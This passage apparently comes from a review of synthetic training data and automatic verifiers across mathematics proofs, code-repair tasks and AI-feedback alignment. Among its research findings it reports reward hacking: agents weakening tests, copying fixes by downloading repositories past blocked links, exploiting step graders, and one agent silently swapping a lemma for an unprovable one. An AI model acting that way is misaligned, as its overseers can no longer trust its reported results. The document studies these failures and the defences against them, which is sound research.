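Some competition problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all functions such that...". At the 2024 IMO, Gemini suggested hundreds of candidate answers to each of these, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained for two to three days on hundreds of thousands of variants of that problem. It solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. A newer version of AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short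 of gold. Experts had translated the competition problems by hand, so the result doesn't test the translator's reliability.

Open provers used the same approach with less computing power. For *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained two translators in different styles and applied both to 928,000 problems. They kept a statement only if Lean compiled it, with a placeholder for the proof, and an LLM judge found that it matched the original problem. This left 1.64 million statements.

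They then ran eight rounds of a loop much like ReST-EM. In each round, a prover made 16 attempts at every statement, Lean checked them, and the researchers trained the next prover on one correct proof per solved statement. An existing prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, made the first round of attempts, so the process began as distillation and continued as self-training. They ended with proofs of more than 800,000 statements. On miniF2F, a test of high-school competition problems, the final model solved 57.6 per cent of the problems within 32 attempts at each, compared with 50.0 per cent for the DeepSeek prover.

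University-level problems were much harder. Goedel-Prover solved 7 of the 644 problems in PutnamBench, which come from an undergraduate competition. Lin and colleagues first counted eight, but one turned out to be misstated. People had prepared the benchmark carefully, but they missed the error, and Lean could not detect it.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its reasoning traces

Most users want mathematics in ordinary language, which a proof assistant's kernel cannot check. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far a model could get with the simpler method of checking final answers. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. A program rewarded correct final answers in mathematics, code that passed its tests, and output in the required format.

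For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and training compares each with the others. An answer with reward r gets the weight (r − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are right, each right one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, whereas STaR does not train on the wrong ones. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group, so the training problems need to match the model's ability.

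The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition whose answers are whole numbers, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its solutions became much longer, and it began to recheck its work without having been shown how in this training. Some of the text was hard to read and mixed languages. The company therefore began training the released model, DeepSeek-R1, with a few thousand readable examples.

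DeepSeek then used its large model as a teacher. It collected about 600,000 reasoning traces by rejection sampling, added 200,000 examples of other tasks, and fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on the combined data. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to a model of that size, the model scored only 47.0 per cent. A small model could evidently learn more from a strong model's traces than from its own attempts, at least with the training DeepSeek gave it. Distilled traces were also attractive as synthetic data because one expensive training run could supply many students.

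DeepSeek had also tried step-by-step graders and abandoned them. It found that steps were hard to define and label, and that a model could learn to exploit the grader. This is a serious objection to the approach in *WizardMath*, because reinforcement learning favors whatever scores well, including output the grader has misjudged. But checking only the answer still lets through false reasoning that ends in the right number, and it cannot be used for a problem whose answer is a proof.

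### Mathematics in late 2026

Provers have improved quickly since Goedel-Prover. In November 2025 Hubert and colleagues reported that AlphaProof solved 56.1 per cent of a held-out part of PutnamBench, though this took about 500 days of processor time per problem. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents now write Lean faster than people can read it. General-purpose models can now do much of the work that once needed dedicated provers. Asher and colleagues gave seven of them one attempt at each of 52 lemmas, on subjects such as Ramsey's theorem and the fundamental group of the circle. The models solved 45 to 52 of the lemmas, at 4 to 53 cents per solved lemma. The lemmas were too easy to rank the models, and the proofs came from existing projects, so some models may have seen them in training.

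The group's larger project was a formal proof of the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture states that a compact set containing a unit line segment in every direction has Hausdorff dimension three, the full dimension of the space. The proof follows a human argument and runs to about 650,000 lines of Lean. A team worked on it from May to early September 2026 with Fuse, software in which people supervise AI agents. By the end, agents working without supervision had become more effective, and one researcher directing two Claude models finished the rest of the proof in two weeks.

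The most important human corrections were to statements. During review, a mathematician noticed that one agent, unable to prove a lemma, had replaced it with a stronger one that was unprovable. People later found three similar errors, including a lemma with a condition that nothing could satisfy. Such a lemma is useless, but Lean accepts a proof of it because anything follows from an impossible condition.

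In response, Asher and colleagues had reviewing agents first look for counterexamples and impossible conditions, then compare each Lean statement with its informal version. They did not measure how many errors this catches. For the finished proof, a script checked that the main theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, since an agent could otherwise assume what it was supposed to prove. Someone still has to read the main theorem and its definitions, but Lean can check the hundreds of thousands of lines of proof.

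How much of this progress is due to synthetic data is only partly known. Google DeepMind has published the number of statements generated for AlphaProof and the method used to generate them, and the Goedel-Prover team has released its statements and proofs. DeepSeek has disclosed how many traces its student models learned from. Much less is known about the two Claude models that finished the Kakeya proof, since Anthropic's training summary for one of them, Claude Opus 5, gives no amounts. It is reasonable to infer that such models practised on large numbers of generated problems with automatic checks, but this inference rests on how well the method worked for other developers.

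## Code, from 2022

A proof checker such as Lean examines every step of an argument, whereas the usual verifier for code only runs the program on some inputs and checks the results. That is enough to filter generated programs without human help, and developers now use it on tasks as large as fixing a bug in a whole software project. But a wrong program can pass if no test triggers the mistake.

### Puzzles that contain their own check

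In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (2022), Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai avoided the need for separate tests by having models write puzzles. A puzzle is a short Python function that returns True for a correct answer. One generated puzzle requires a number that gives 174,653 when 50,000 is added, and the solution returns 174,653 − 50,000. Another requires a palindrome that contains "Hello", "there" and "you!" exactly 4,600 times each. The solution writes each word 4,600 times, then appends the whole string in reverse.

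The researchers prompted a model with samples from 155 human-written puzzles and had it write more. They discarded about half of the new puzzles because they were duplicates, did not parse or had trivial answers, such as a whole number between −10 and 100. The model then made 128 attempts at each remaining puzzle, and a Python interpreter ran every attempt with a one-second limit. The researchers kept up to eight correct solutions per puzzle and collected a million puzzle-solution pairs from each of four models.

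GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, solved 7.5 per cent of 228 held-out puzzles within 100 attempts at each. After fine-tuning on its own verified pairs it solved 20.6 per cent, and after fine-tuning on verified pairs from OpenAI's stronger Codex it solved 38.2 per cent. With a million Codex pairs that had not been filtered for correctness, it solved only 21.5 per cent. Dropping the filter therefore lowered the score almost as much as generating the pairs with the much weaker GPT-Neo instead of Codex. The held-out puzzles had the same format as the training data, though, and ordinary requests in English do not come with a function that checks the answer.

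### Real code as a starting point

By 2023 developers wanted models that could follow such requests, and they often used ChatGPT to write the training data. Code Alpaca started from 21 example tasks and had ChatGPT produce 20,000 more like them. WizardCoder used five rewriting rules to make Code Alpaca's tasks more complex. *Magicoder* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argued that both datasets reproduce the habits of the model that generated them and are limited by the narrow range of the starting tasks.

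Their alternative, OSS-Instruct, uses open-source code as seed data. They took 1 to 15 consecutive lines from each of 80,000 files and asked ChatGPT to write a problem inspired by them and a solution. One line of shell script that runs a program called makeErrorFile.py led to a request for a Python program that generates an error file from a dataset. A few import lines, one of them for a library about electric motors, led to a request for an agent that learns to control a motor. After removing duplicates, they had about 75,000 examples. Unlike Haluptzok and colleagues, they kept flawed examples, such as incomplete solutions, because they believed a model could still learn from them.

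They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama and tested it on HumanEval, 164 short Python problems, and on HumanEval+, which has about 80 times as many tests for the same problems:

| Fine-tuning data | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 34.1 |
| WizardCoder's | 48.2 | 40.9 |
| OSS-Instruct | 60.4 | 55.5 |
| OSS-Instruct, then 110,000 examples made by WizardCoder's method | 70.7 | 66.5 |

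Real seeds most likely helped by adding variety, since different snippets led the generator to write examples about shell scripts, banking systems and motor control. The new examples also resembled HumanEval less than Code Alpaca's did, so the gain probably did not come from similarity to the test.

When Wei, Wang and colleagues trained a model directly on 75,000 real functions paired with their comments, its HumanEval+ score stayed at 34.1 and its average score in six other programming languages fell from 29.6 to 24.1. They blame noise and inconsistency in the pairs.

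They also replaced ChatGPT with Mixtral, an open model that scores 39.6 on HumanEval+. A student trained on 20,000 of Mixtral's examples scored 55.5. They suggest that the snippets helped Mixtral write better solutions, and that fine-tuning drew out abilities the student already had from pretraining. But none of these comparisons removed only the snippets, so they do not show how much of the gain came from them.

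### Manufacturing a bug

Each HumanEval problem requires a single function, whereas professional programmers often have to change large existing projects. SWE-bench tests the ability to make such changes, using real bug reports from GitHub and each project's tests as the verifier. People have checked the 500 problems in its best-known version, SWE-bench Verified. According to *Tev* (2026), the first training sets for such work also collected real reports, and later ones used manufactured problems.

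The procedure needs a container, a packaged copy of a project with all the software it depends on, so that the tests run the same way on any machine. Suppose a library converts durations such as "-1h30m" into minutes, and all 200 of its tests pass inside the container. A generator edits the code so that the minus sign applies only to the hours. The library now converts "-1h30m" to −60 + 30 = −30 minutes instead of −90.

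The pipeline runs the tests again and 3 of them fail. These are the task's fail-to-pass tests, which must fail before the fix and pass after it. The other 197 check that a repair doesn't break something else. Undoing the edit makes all 200 pass, so the task has a solution. A language model then reads the edit and the output of a failing test, and writes in a bug report that negative durations come out wrong and that "-1h30m" should give −90.

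The model being trained receives the report and the broken project, but not the edit. It searches the files, changes code and runs programs. When it finishes, the pipeline restores the test files, in case the model has altered them, and runs all 200 tests. If the generator had put its bug in a function that no test calls, every test would still have passed and the pipeline would have discarded the task. Reverting an old change works the same way, except that the project once really had the fault or lacked the feature.

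Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, used this procedure to make 50,137 tasks from 128 Python projects. Because tasks from the same project share a container, the whole set cost $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time. They compared several ways of making bugs by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter student on an equal number of successful repairs for each:

| How the bug was made | Attempts that broke a test | Cost per attempt | Student's score on SWE-bench Verified |
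|---|---|---|---|
| A model inserts a bug on request | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 5.7% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 8.8% |
| A program makes random changes | 40.2% | 0.00¢ | 8.6% |
| A model reverts an earlier change | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 9.2% |

The last three scores are too close to rank. Bugs made on request were clearly less useful, perhaps because they were small, with a median of three lines changed.

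For their main result, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt the tasks, then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,016 of Claude's successful trajectories. The Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.8 to 40.2 per cent.

### Larger sets and better-matched tasks

Later developers built far more containers, which is expensive. *Change2Task* (2026) cites 45,320 environments for daVinci-Env, at a cost of about $891,000, and 807,693 for SWE-Universe. DaVinci-Env cost nearly $20 per environment, compared with less than 3 cents per task for SWE-smith, but its environments cover more than 12,800 projects. That breadth is useful, because Yang, Lieret and colleagues found that student models performed better when the same number of trajectories came from more projects.

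*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes Scale-SWE, which derives about 100,000 tasks from real changes. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, went the other way and trained a very small model by reinforcement learning on about 1,500 generated tasks. The reported gains on SWE-bench Verified are:

| Training set | Tasks | Model trained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 50,137 | 32 billion parameters | 6.8% | 40.2% |
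| Scale-SWE | about 100,000 | 30 billion parameters | 22.0% | 64.0% |
| FrogNano | about 1,500 | 4 billion parameters | 39.4% | 61.5% |

These gains cannot be used to rank the datasets, because the studies used different models, training methods and scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). Kim and colleagues' model scored only 8.3 per cent in a widely used scaffold, and switching to a simpler one more than quadrupled that score before any training.

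Closer comparisons give conflicting results on whether real tasks are better. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* reports that a model trained on SWE-smith did slightly worse than one trained the same way on SWE-Gym, a much smaller set of real tasks, and concludes that real data is inherently more effective. Kim and colleagues found a small advantage for generated tasks, with their model scoring 49.1 per cent after training on about 300 of them and 48.0 per cent after training on about 300 real ones.

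The difference may be that Kim and colleagues matched the difficulty of the tasks to the model. They rewrote generated tasks until the current model succeeded in about half of its attempts, and they also filtered the real tasks to suit it. In one case they changed only a task's description, not its code, fix or tests. The model never succeeded with a vague description and always succeeded with one that named the faulty method and the error message. It succeeded half the time when the description stated the required behaviour precisely but not where the fault was. They made a new batch of tasks for each improved version of the model, and its score rose in all five rounds.

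Task difficulty seems to matter less when a student model is trained to imitate a teacher. Yang, Lieret and colleagues fine-tuned student models on successful trajectories from easier and harder tasks and found no clear relation between difficulty and the students' scores.

### Qwen3-Coder-Next

In early 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open model whose large training run combined these methods. It has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how its developers made about 800,000 repair tasks in more than nine programming languages by inserting bugs into projects that already had containers. They kept a bug only if it made existing tests fail and removing it made them pass again.

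Most of the mid-training data was natural, including about 600 billion tokens of code arranged by project. The developers wanted only enough synthetic data to make the model reliable at common tasks, because too much can make its responses less varied and the model harder to adapt later. To produce single-question examples, they gave a web document to a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, and asked for several questions and answers based on it. The generator could skip poor or incoherent documents, which reduced the risk of invented answers. They also tried rewriting documents as encyclopedia articles, but the generator sometimes made up references and web addresses, so they allowed only rewrites that preserved the original content.

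The same large model was the teacher for agent work. It attempted the repair tasks in six scaffolds, and the developers removed trajectories that failed the task, never finished or contained malformed tool calls. Scores on SWE-bench Verified and a multilingual version rose steadily with more mid-training tokens when the trained model worked in the scaffold that had produced its trajectories. The improvement carried over only weakly to other scaffolds, evidently because much of what the model learned was how to operate a particular set of tools. Training on OpenHands trajectories, for example, helped little in SWE-agent, while the reverse worked moderately well.

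The released model scored between 70.6 and 71.3 per cent on SWE-bench Verified in three scaffolds, about the same as open models several times its size. The developers do not report how it would have scored without the 800,000 synthetic tasks.

### A model that breaks code and repairs it

In self-play, one copy of a model sets tasks for another. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave a 32-billion-parameter Meta model software projects in containers, without bug reports or instructions for running the tests. In one role, the model works out how to run the tests, breaks the code, and removes or weakens tests to hide the bug. In the other, it tries to repair the code, using the removed or weakened tests in place of a bug report.

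A program first checks that the bug makes some tests fail and that weakening the tests hides some of those failures. It also restores each changed file on its own. If restoring a file does not make at least one failing test pass, the file was not needed for the bug, and the program rejects the task.

The reward for making a bug depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails the checks
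- −0.8 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

The reward is 0.775 for a bug that the model repairs in one of eight attempts and 0.1 for a bug that it repairs in four. The formula is adapted from Absolute Zero, an earlier self-play method for short programs.

The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 harder problems. Throughout training it scored higher than a copy trained in the same containers with human-written reports and tests. Both benchmarks use written reports, which the self-play model had not seen during this training, so its gains did not come only from learning the test format.

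When told only to introduce bugs, the model made trivial ones, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and learned least from them. Telling it to delete substantial code or revert old changes worked better. Training only on bugs from earlier runs was also worse than making new ones. Rewarding every valid bug equally worked almost as well as the graded reward. Wei, Sun and colleagues suggest that a single noisy success rate gives the model little information about what makes a bug hard.

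*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later tried the method on another model, with a much smaller gain. It started from 101 real issues and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7 to 29.1 per cent. In a preliminary check of 63 generated bugs, the model failed all four attempts at 47 of them and succeeded in all four at 3. As with DeepSeek-R1, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical results, so 79 per cent of these bugs were useless for training.

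A somewhat stronger teacher model repaired 17 of the 47 bugs at least once. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the student on repairs that the teacher could make reliably, then returned to reinforcement learning on bugs that the student could now sometimes repair. This raised the score to 31.7 per cent. Their self-play run shows that self-play stalls when a model sets itself bugs it cannot repair, but the run was too small to refute the earlier result.

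### Wrong code that passes

All these methods treat passing the tests as success. In the duration example, a repair could apply the minus sign to the minutes but not to the seconds. If no test includes a negative duration with seconds, the wrong repair passes and training rewards it.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, measured how often wrong repairs pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They wrote stronger tests and used them to recheck 11,041 passing repairs by 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these, or 19.8 per cent, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent. In one task from the web framework Django, the program had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 repairs without the conversion passed. Earlier studies cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) had found lower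 rates, 7.8 and 12.75 per cent, using other methods and fewer agents.

The effect of grading errors on training depends on the kind of error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) chose each problem with probability p and reversed the test results for all attempts at it. A reversal turns each attempt's training weight A into −A, so the average weight is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A. At p = 0.2, training still pushes in the right direction on average, at 60 per cent strength. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored within a point of one trained on correct results, although the uncertainty allows a loss of nearly three points. When a 4-billion-parameter language model judged the code without running it, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.704, though this was a single run.

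A weak test makes systematic errors, accepting the same wrong program every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems. Zhang rewarded one group using the original tests, about three per problem, and the other using about a hundred generated tests per problem. The weak tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points, and an audit confirmed that nearly half of the programs behind this inflation were wrong. Yet the two groups finished only 0.2 points apart on held-out problems. The model already made the same mistakes before training, and they did not become more common during training.

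This is reassuring only for small models and short programs. Larger agents have found ways to avoid doing the task. Qwen3-Coder-Next's developers had removed the obvious links to later versions of each project, which contained the correct fix, but during reinforcement learning the model learned to reconnect to GitHub or download the project again and copy the fix. The developers then blocked any command that combined a repository address with a download tool, and a manual inspection found that the copying had stopped. FrogNano tried to cheat in 2 to 3 per cent of trajectories, mostly by weakening the tests, but never succeeded because the software restored the test files before grading. The environment can also be at fault. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that careless validation can accept containers in which the intended tests never run.

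Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened weak tests in two steps. They first had a model write tests for lines that the existing tests did not reach. They then had it write plausible but wrong repairs, and added tests to reject any that passed. For problems with no tests, Qwen3-Coder-Next's developers generated many candidate tests and kept those on which independently written solutions agreed most, though solutions that share a mistake will also agree.

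Stricter tests can reject correct code. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the new tests for 53 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks at first depended on details of the official fix, and Yu, Cao and colleagues had to revise or remove those tests. For one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests cut the pass rate of wrong solutions from 20.28 to 3.00 per cent, but also cut that of correct solutions from 100 to 80.52 per cent. The developers kept the new tests because they judged the problem to be hard, with many subtleties that the original tests had missed.

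## Instructions, preferences and principles, from 2022

No test suite can check whether a model gave good advice, or whether it refused a dangerous request without insulting the user. Until 2022 developers mostly relied on people for this, who wrote example answers and compared pairs of model answers. Developers used the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would choose and scores answers during reinforcement learning. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), typically needs tens of thousands of comparisons. Two papers in December 2022 replaced much of the human work with model output, using models to write instructions and answers in one case and to judge answers in the other.

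### Instructions from 175 examples

A pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a request with irrelevant or repetitive text instead of an answer. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write the data that taught it to follow instructions. They and their lab colleagues wrote 175 tasks with one example each, then repeated four steps:

1. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six human-written and two generated earlier, and had it write new ones.
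2. GPT-3 labelled each new instruction as a classification task or not.
3. GPT-3 wrote an example, usually the input first and then the output. For classification tasks it chose the label first, because otherwise it favoured one label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, it usually wrote correct sentences.
4. A program discarded instructions that overlapped too much with existing ones or mentioned things such as images, and added the rest to the pool.

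This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92 per cent described a valid task, but only 58 per cent had an acceptable output and 54 per cent were right in every part.

Training on this flawed data still raised GPT-3's score for overlap with reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 unseen tasks. An early version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, trained on human-written answers, scored 40.8. Much of what GPT-3 lacked was the habit of answering and then stopping, which it could learn even from wrong answers. The gains nearly levelled off after 16,000 instructions. Replacing the answers with ones from a later InstructGPT improved results by a further 10 per cent, so by then better answers helped more than additional instructions.

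That last experiment was distillation, and many developers later used stronger models to generate training data. Liu and colleagues describe UltraChat, for which two copies of ChatGPT held whole conversations, with one playing the user.

### Constitutional AI

An earlier Anthropic assistant often answered sensitive questions with "I can't answer that", because the crowdworkers who labelled its training data had rewarded evasive answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human labels for harmfulness with 16 written principles, called a constitution, but kept the human labels for helpfulness.

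The first phase starts with a model trained only to be helpful. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a made-up app. The developers then have the model list how its answer is harmful, and it writes that hacking invades privacy and is possibly illegal. Next they have it rewrite the answer to remove the harm. The revision advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble. The prompt and the revision, without the critique, become a fine-tuning example.

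Bai and colleagues did this four times in a row for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts and a model wrote the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with answers to ordinary requests.

In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the wifi prompt. Suppose answer A refuses with a lecture, while answer B refuses, explains why and suggests asking the neighbour for guest access. A separate feedback model receives both answers and a principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The developers use the probabilities this model assigns to "A" and "B", say 0.2 and 0.8, as the label for the preference pair.

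The reward model gives the answers scores r_A and r_B. It predicts that B is better with probability σ(r_B − r_A), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training minimises

−0.8 log σ(r_B − r_A) − 0.2 log σ(r_A − r_B)

The loss is lowest when r_B − r_A = ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. With a label of 1 for B and 0 for A, training would widen the gap without limit, and Bai and colleagues found that such labels worked much worse. The feedback model was nearly always certain when it reasoned before choosing, so they restricted its probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent, which limits the gap to about 0.41.

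They labelled one pair per prompt, added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained a reward model on both. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as in RLHF.

The critiques mattered less than the method's description suggests. Many were inaccurate or overstated, yet the first revision nearly always removed most of the harmful content. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked about as well.

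Crowdworkers tested the models by talking to two at a time and choosing the better answer at each step. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions. They judged the models trained with AI feedback more harmless than those trained with human feedback, and only slightly less helpful.

But the test conditions favoured the new method. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers in this test to prefer an explanation to an evasive answer when both were harmless. The people who labelled the rival model's training data had not been told this, so new human labels made under the same instruction might have closed part of the gap. Too much training also made the new model harsh, or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

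### AI labels against human labels

Google researchers ran a cleaner comparison. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from a large PaLM 2 model for the same answer pairs. They used each to train a small PaLM 2 model. Three people rated each set of answers. Because both methods produced longer summaries, which raters may favour, the researchers also estimated win rates for answers of equal length:

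| Comparison | Summaries | Same, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Same, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels beat the starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels beat the starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

On prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, raters judged 88 per cent of answers harmless after training with AI labels, compared with 76 per cent after training with human labels and 64 per cent before either kind of training.

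The AI labels also cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The reward model trained on them predicted human choices between summaries with 74.2 per cent accuracy, against 79.3 per cent for the one trained on human labels, but this made no significant difference to the finished model. Using both kinds of label together was no better than using human labels alone.

Smaller labelling models were more influenced by the order in which they saw two summaries. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order, the smallest PaLM 2 chose the same position both times in 56 per cent of cases, against 18 per cent for the largest. They therefore asked once in each order and averaged the answers. In one experiment, the model that scored the answers was the same one that training started from, and the trained model still beat it 66 per cent of the time in helpful dialogue. Later self-rewarding methods build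 on the possibility that a model can improve by learning from its own scores.

Open-model developers had few human comparisons to work with. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui, Yuan and colleagues collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 scored the four answers together, rating each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also wrote a critique of every answer, which brought the total to more than a million pieces of feedback. A reward model trained only on the scores predicted human choices with 66.8 per cent accuracy, averaged over four human-labelled datasets, compared with 60.1 per cent for Ziya, an earlier open reward model.

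Cui and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a 13-billion-parameter chat model, and its average win rate against OpenAI models rose from 52.9 to 69.7 per cent. GPT-4 had both supplied the training labels and judged the comparisons, so they had people check 266 of them. The average win rate was 64.3 per cent when people judged and 67.3 when GPT-4 did, but these were close partly because larger disagreements on individual sets of prompts offset each other. On one set, the model's win rate was 61.0 per cent according to GPT-4 and 46.3 according to people, while on another it was 57.1 according to GPT-4 and 68.1 according to people.

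NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company aligned its chat model using mostly synthetic data. NVIDIA also released the reward model so that other developers could score their own generated answers.

### Disagreement and imported values

Critics object that generated preferences erase disagreement between people and replace it with the generator's values. If 60 per cent of users prefer blunt answers and 40 per cent prefer gentle ones, an accurate label is 0.6, which gives blunt answers a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning trains the model to earn higher reward, so it pushes the model toward bluntness for everyone. This happens with human labels too, because the disagreement is lost by using a single reward for all users.

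AI labels add the second problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes them as replacing the human probability of preferring an answer with a model's. If the human probability of preferring the less gentle answer is 0.6 but the model's is 0.3, training favours gentle answers, against the majority's preference.

The usual evidence that AI labellers agree with people covers few contested cases. Lee and colleagues report that their best AI labeller matched human choices between summaries 78 per cent of the time, compared with 73 to 77 per cent agreement between people. But they measured the 78 per cent only on pairs where the human rater was highly confident. Before comparing GPT-4's win rates with people's, Cui and colleagues dropped every pair on which three annotators gave three different verdicts.

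Defenders reply that human labels are also a poor record of human values. In Cui and colleagues' study, any two student annotators agreed on only 55 to 58 per cent of 400 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with each annotator slightly more often, and with their majority 68.6 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes prefer sycophantic answers, which repeat the user's opinion even when it is wrong, and that fine-tuning on synthetic examples can reduce sycophancy in models. Bai and colleagues add that people can read and criticise 16 principles but cannot summarise tens of thousands of labels. They also admit that they chose their principles ad hoc, and that a wider group should write them in future.

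The student figures are better evidence against the charge of lower quality than against the charge of flattening, because a labeller that follows the majority closely also leaves out the minority. The concern about imported values applies more strongly to AI labels than to human ones, because the quirks of many annotators partly cancel out, while GPT-4's are repeated across a million judgments and then in every model trained on them. Lee and colleagues warn that training can amplify such biases, and they recommend trained human experts for medicine, law and employment. The statistical review describes a compromise in which a small set of good human labels is used to correct the bias in a large set of AI labels, though this cannot restore views that the human sample leaves out.

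### Written criteria

A preference label records which answer is better but not why. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with the same title as the review, describes how AI feedback grew from such labels to rubrics, lists of criteria for a particular prompt. An LLM judge checks each criterion, and the reward is a weighted average:

r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

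Here c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not, and w is the criterion's weight. Suppose a user asks about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner. The rubric might give 5 points for warning about bleeding, 3 for suggesting a pharmacist or doctor, and 2 for plain language. A plainly written warning about bleeding that mentions no pharmacist or doctor would get 7/10. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that the rewards in mathematics and code are a special case, with a single criterion that a program can check. A model can also write the rubrics, which are then synthetic data too.

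Rubrics can also make up for weaknesses in automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work on mathematics in which rubrics penalise false reasoning that a check of the final answer would miss. It also cites a study in which combining checkable rewards for problems with definite answers with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than either alone. But a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as with the step-by-step graders that DeepSeek abandoned.

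OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues described in December 2024, teaches the model the rules, whereas in Constitutional AI the principles guide the production of data and the trained model need not learn them. A reasoning model is first given a request and the relevant safety policy, and reasons about the policy before answering. A judge filters the results. The developers then delete the policy from the prompt and fine-tune on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so the model must learn to recall the policy unaided. Reinforcement learning follows, with a judge that has access to the policy. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour in such models to the pretrained base model.

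### Documents about how AI systems behave

If unsafe habits come from pretraining, developers can try to change the pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents, such as news articles, lectures and science fiction, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. Each document shows an AI facing a tempting choice, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own.

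They tested the models on two-choice questions about such scenarios. The generated documents covered the scenarios in one set of questions but not the other. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning:

| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios covered by documents | Scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
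| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column is better evidence, because each covered question had nearly 3,000 documents written about scenarios like it. After identical fine-tuning and preference training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first model chose badly on 34 per cent of the covered questions and the last on 9 per cent. Adding a tenth as many documents, only at the end of pretraining, worked almost as well.

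Some results did not fit the idea that models imitate the AI systems described in their training data. After the later training, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary web text. Documents about well-behaved AI also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples makes a model misbehave broadly. The average score on seven capability tests fell from 0.49 to between 0.45 and 0.47, though with one training run per model, some of the drop may be chance. Answering two-choice questions is also very different from acting autonomously as an agent.

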